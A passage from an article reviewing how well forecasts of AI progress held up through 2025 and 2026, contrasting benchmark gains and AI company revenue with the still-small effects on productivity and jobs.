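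LEAP's members are revising their views, and superforecasters have changed theirs most. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. These revisions are small compared with the AI Futures Project's. The panel's short-term misses were nearly all in the same direction, although they don't prove that its long-term dates are wrong.

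### Predictions that came too soon

jessicata reached nearly the opposite verdict from Todd. In her yearly review she found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. By her marks, eight of eleven were too optimistic. One person had expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, when the best model she cites managed 37.2%. Marcus was right that no system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

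She warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. The AI Forecast Ledger has the same slant by design, since it records the "loudest" predictions. As of September 2026, it listed one of its five settled forecasts as correct.

Todd and jessicata can both be right. If a hundred people privately forecast a benchmark score, with an average of 40%, and only the ten who expect more than 70% publish their forecasts, a result of 50% would be above the average forecast but below every published one. The two reviews also cover different periods. The survey that Epoch reviewed suggests that well-informed enthusiasts were about right on benchmarks in 2025, while many of Todd's examples of slow forecasts come from 2026.

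Two of the failed claims about 2025 came from the heads of AI companies. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. He was wrong. To meet that standard, AI would have to beat experts at the things they do best, as well as know more facts than anyone alive, which it already did. Around the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about five hours, and AI could solve only about 40% of FrontierMath problems. Musk has since moved the date to 2027 or 2028.

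Altman's claim is harder to judge. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). The first part came true for programming. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents designed as general personal assistants struggled to attract many users, as *AI 2027* had predicted.

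The second half of Altman's prediction did not come true. At the end of 2025 people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks, and METR's trial found only a modest speed-up for software developers. These gains fall well short of a material change in what companies in general produce. Read as a firm forecast, Altman's sentence was right about one profession but wrong about the economy, though he wrote "may" and can say that he never made one.

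### Why tests ran ahead and workplaces lagged

Forecasters who underestimated the benchmarks were often right to expect little change in the economy. Todd and most others predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he reports that there have been none. According to Epoch, Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

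One explanation is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, as Epoch notes about RE-Bench. Companies also have to find out where they can trust an agent, reorganize work around it and check its output. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news stories, lists press reports from October that coding agents had produced more code but not more shipped software.

Revenue is the exception. It measures what customers will pay for, and it grew faster than superforecasters, Epoch's respondents and even *AI 2027* expected. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But the forecasters underestimated only a small part of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July, which is about a third of one percent of American output, so it could double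 again without showing up in national figures. Press reports in October also put OpenAI's revenue below the company's own projections.

It isn't clear yet whether AI's effects on work are delayed or will stay small. If they are delayed, firms that adopted agents in 2025 should be producing noticeably more per worker by 2027, even without upgrading to newer models. If benchmark scores keep rising but output per worker doesn't, the economists and superforecasters who expected slow change will have been right about the economy, even though they were wrong about nearly every benchmark.
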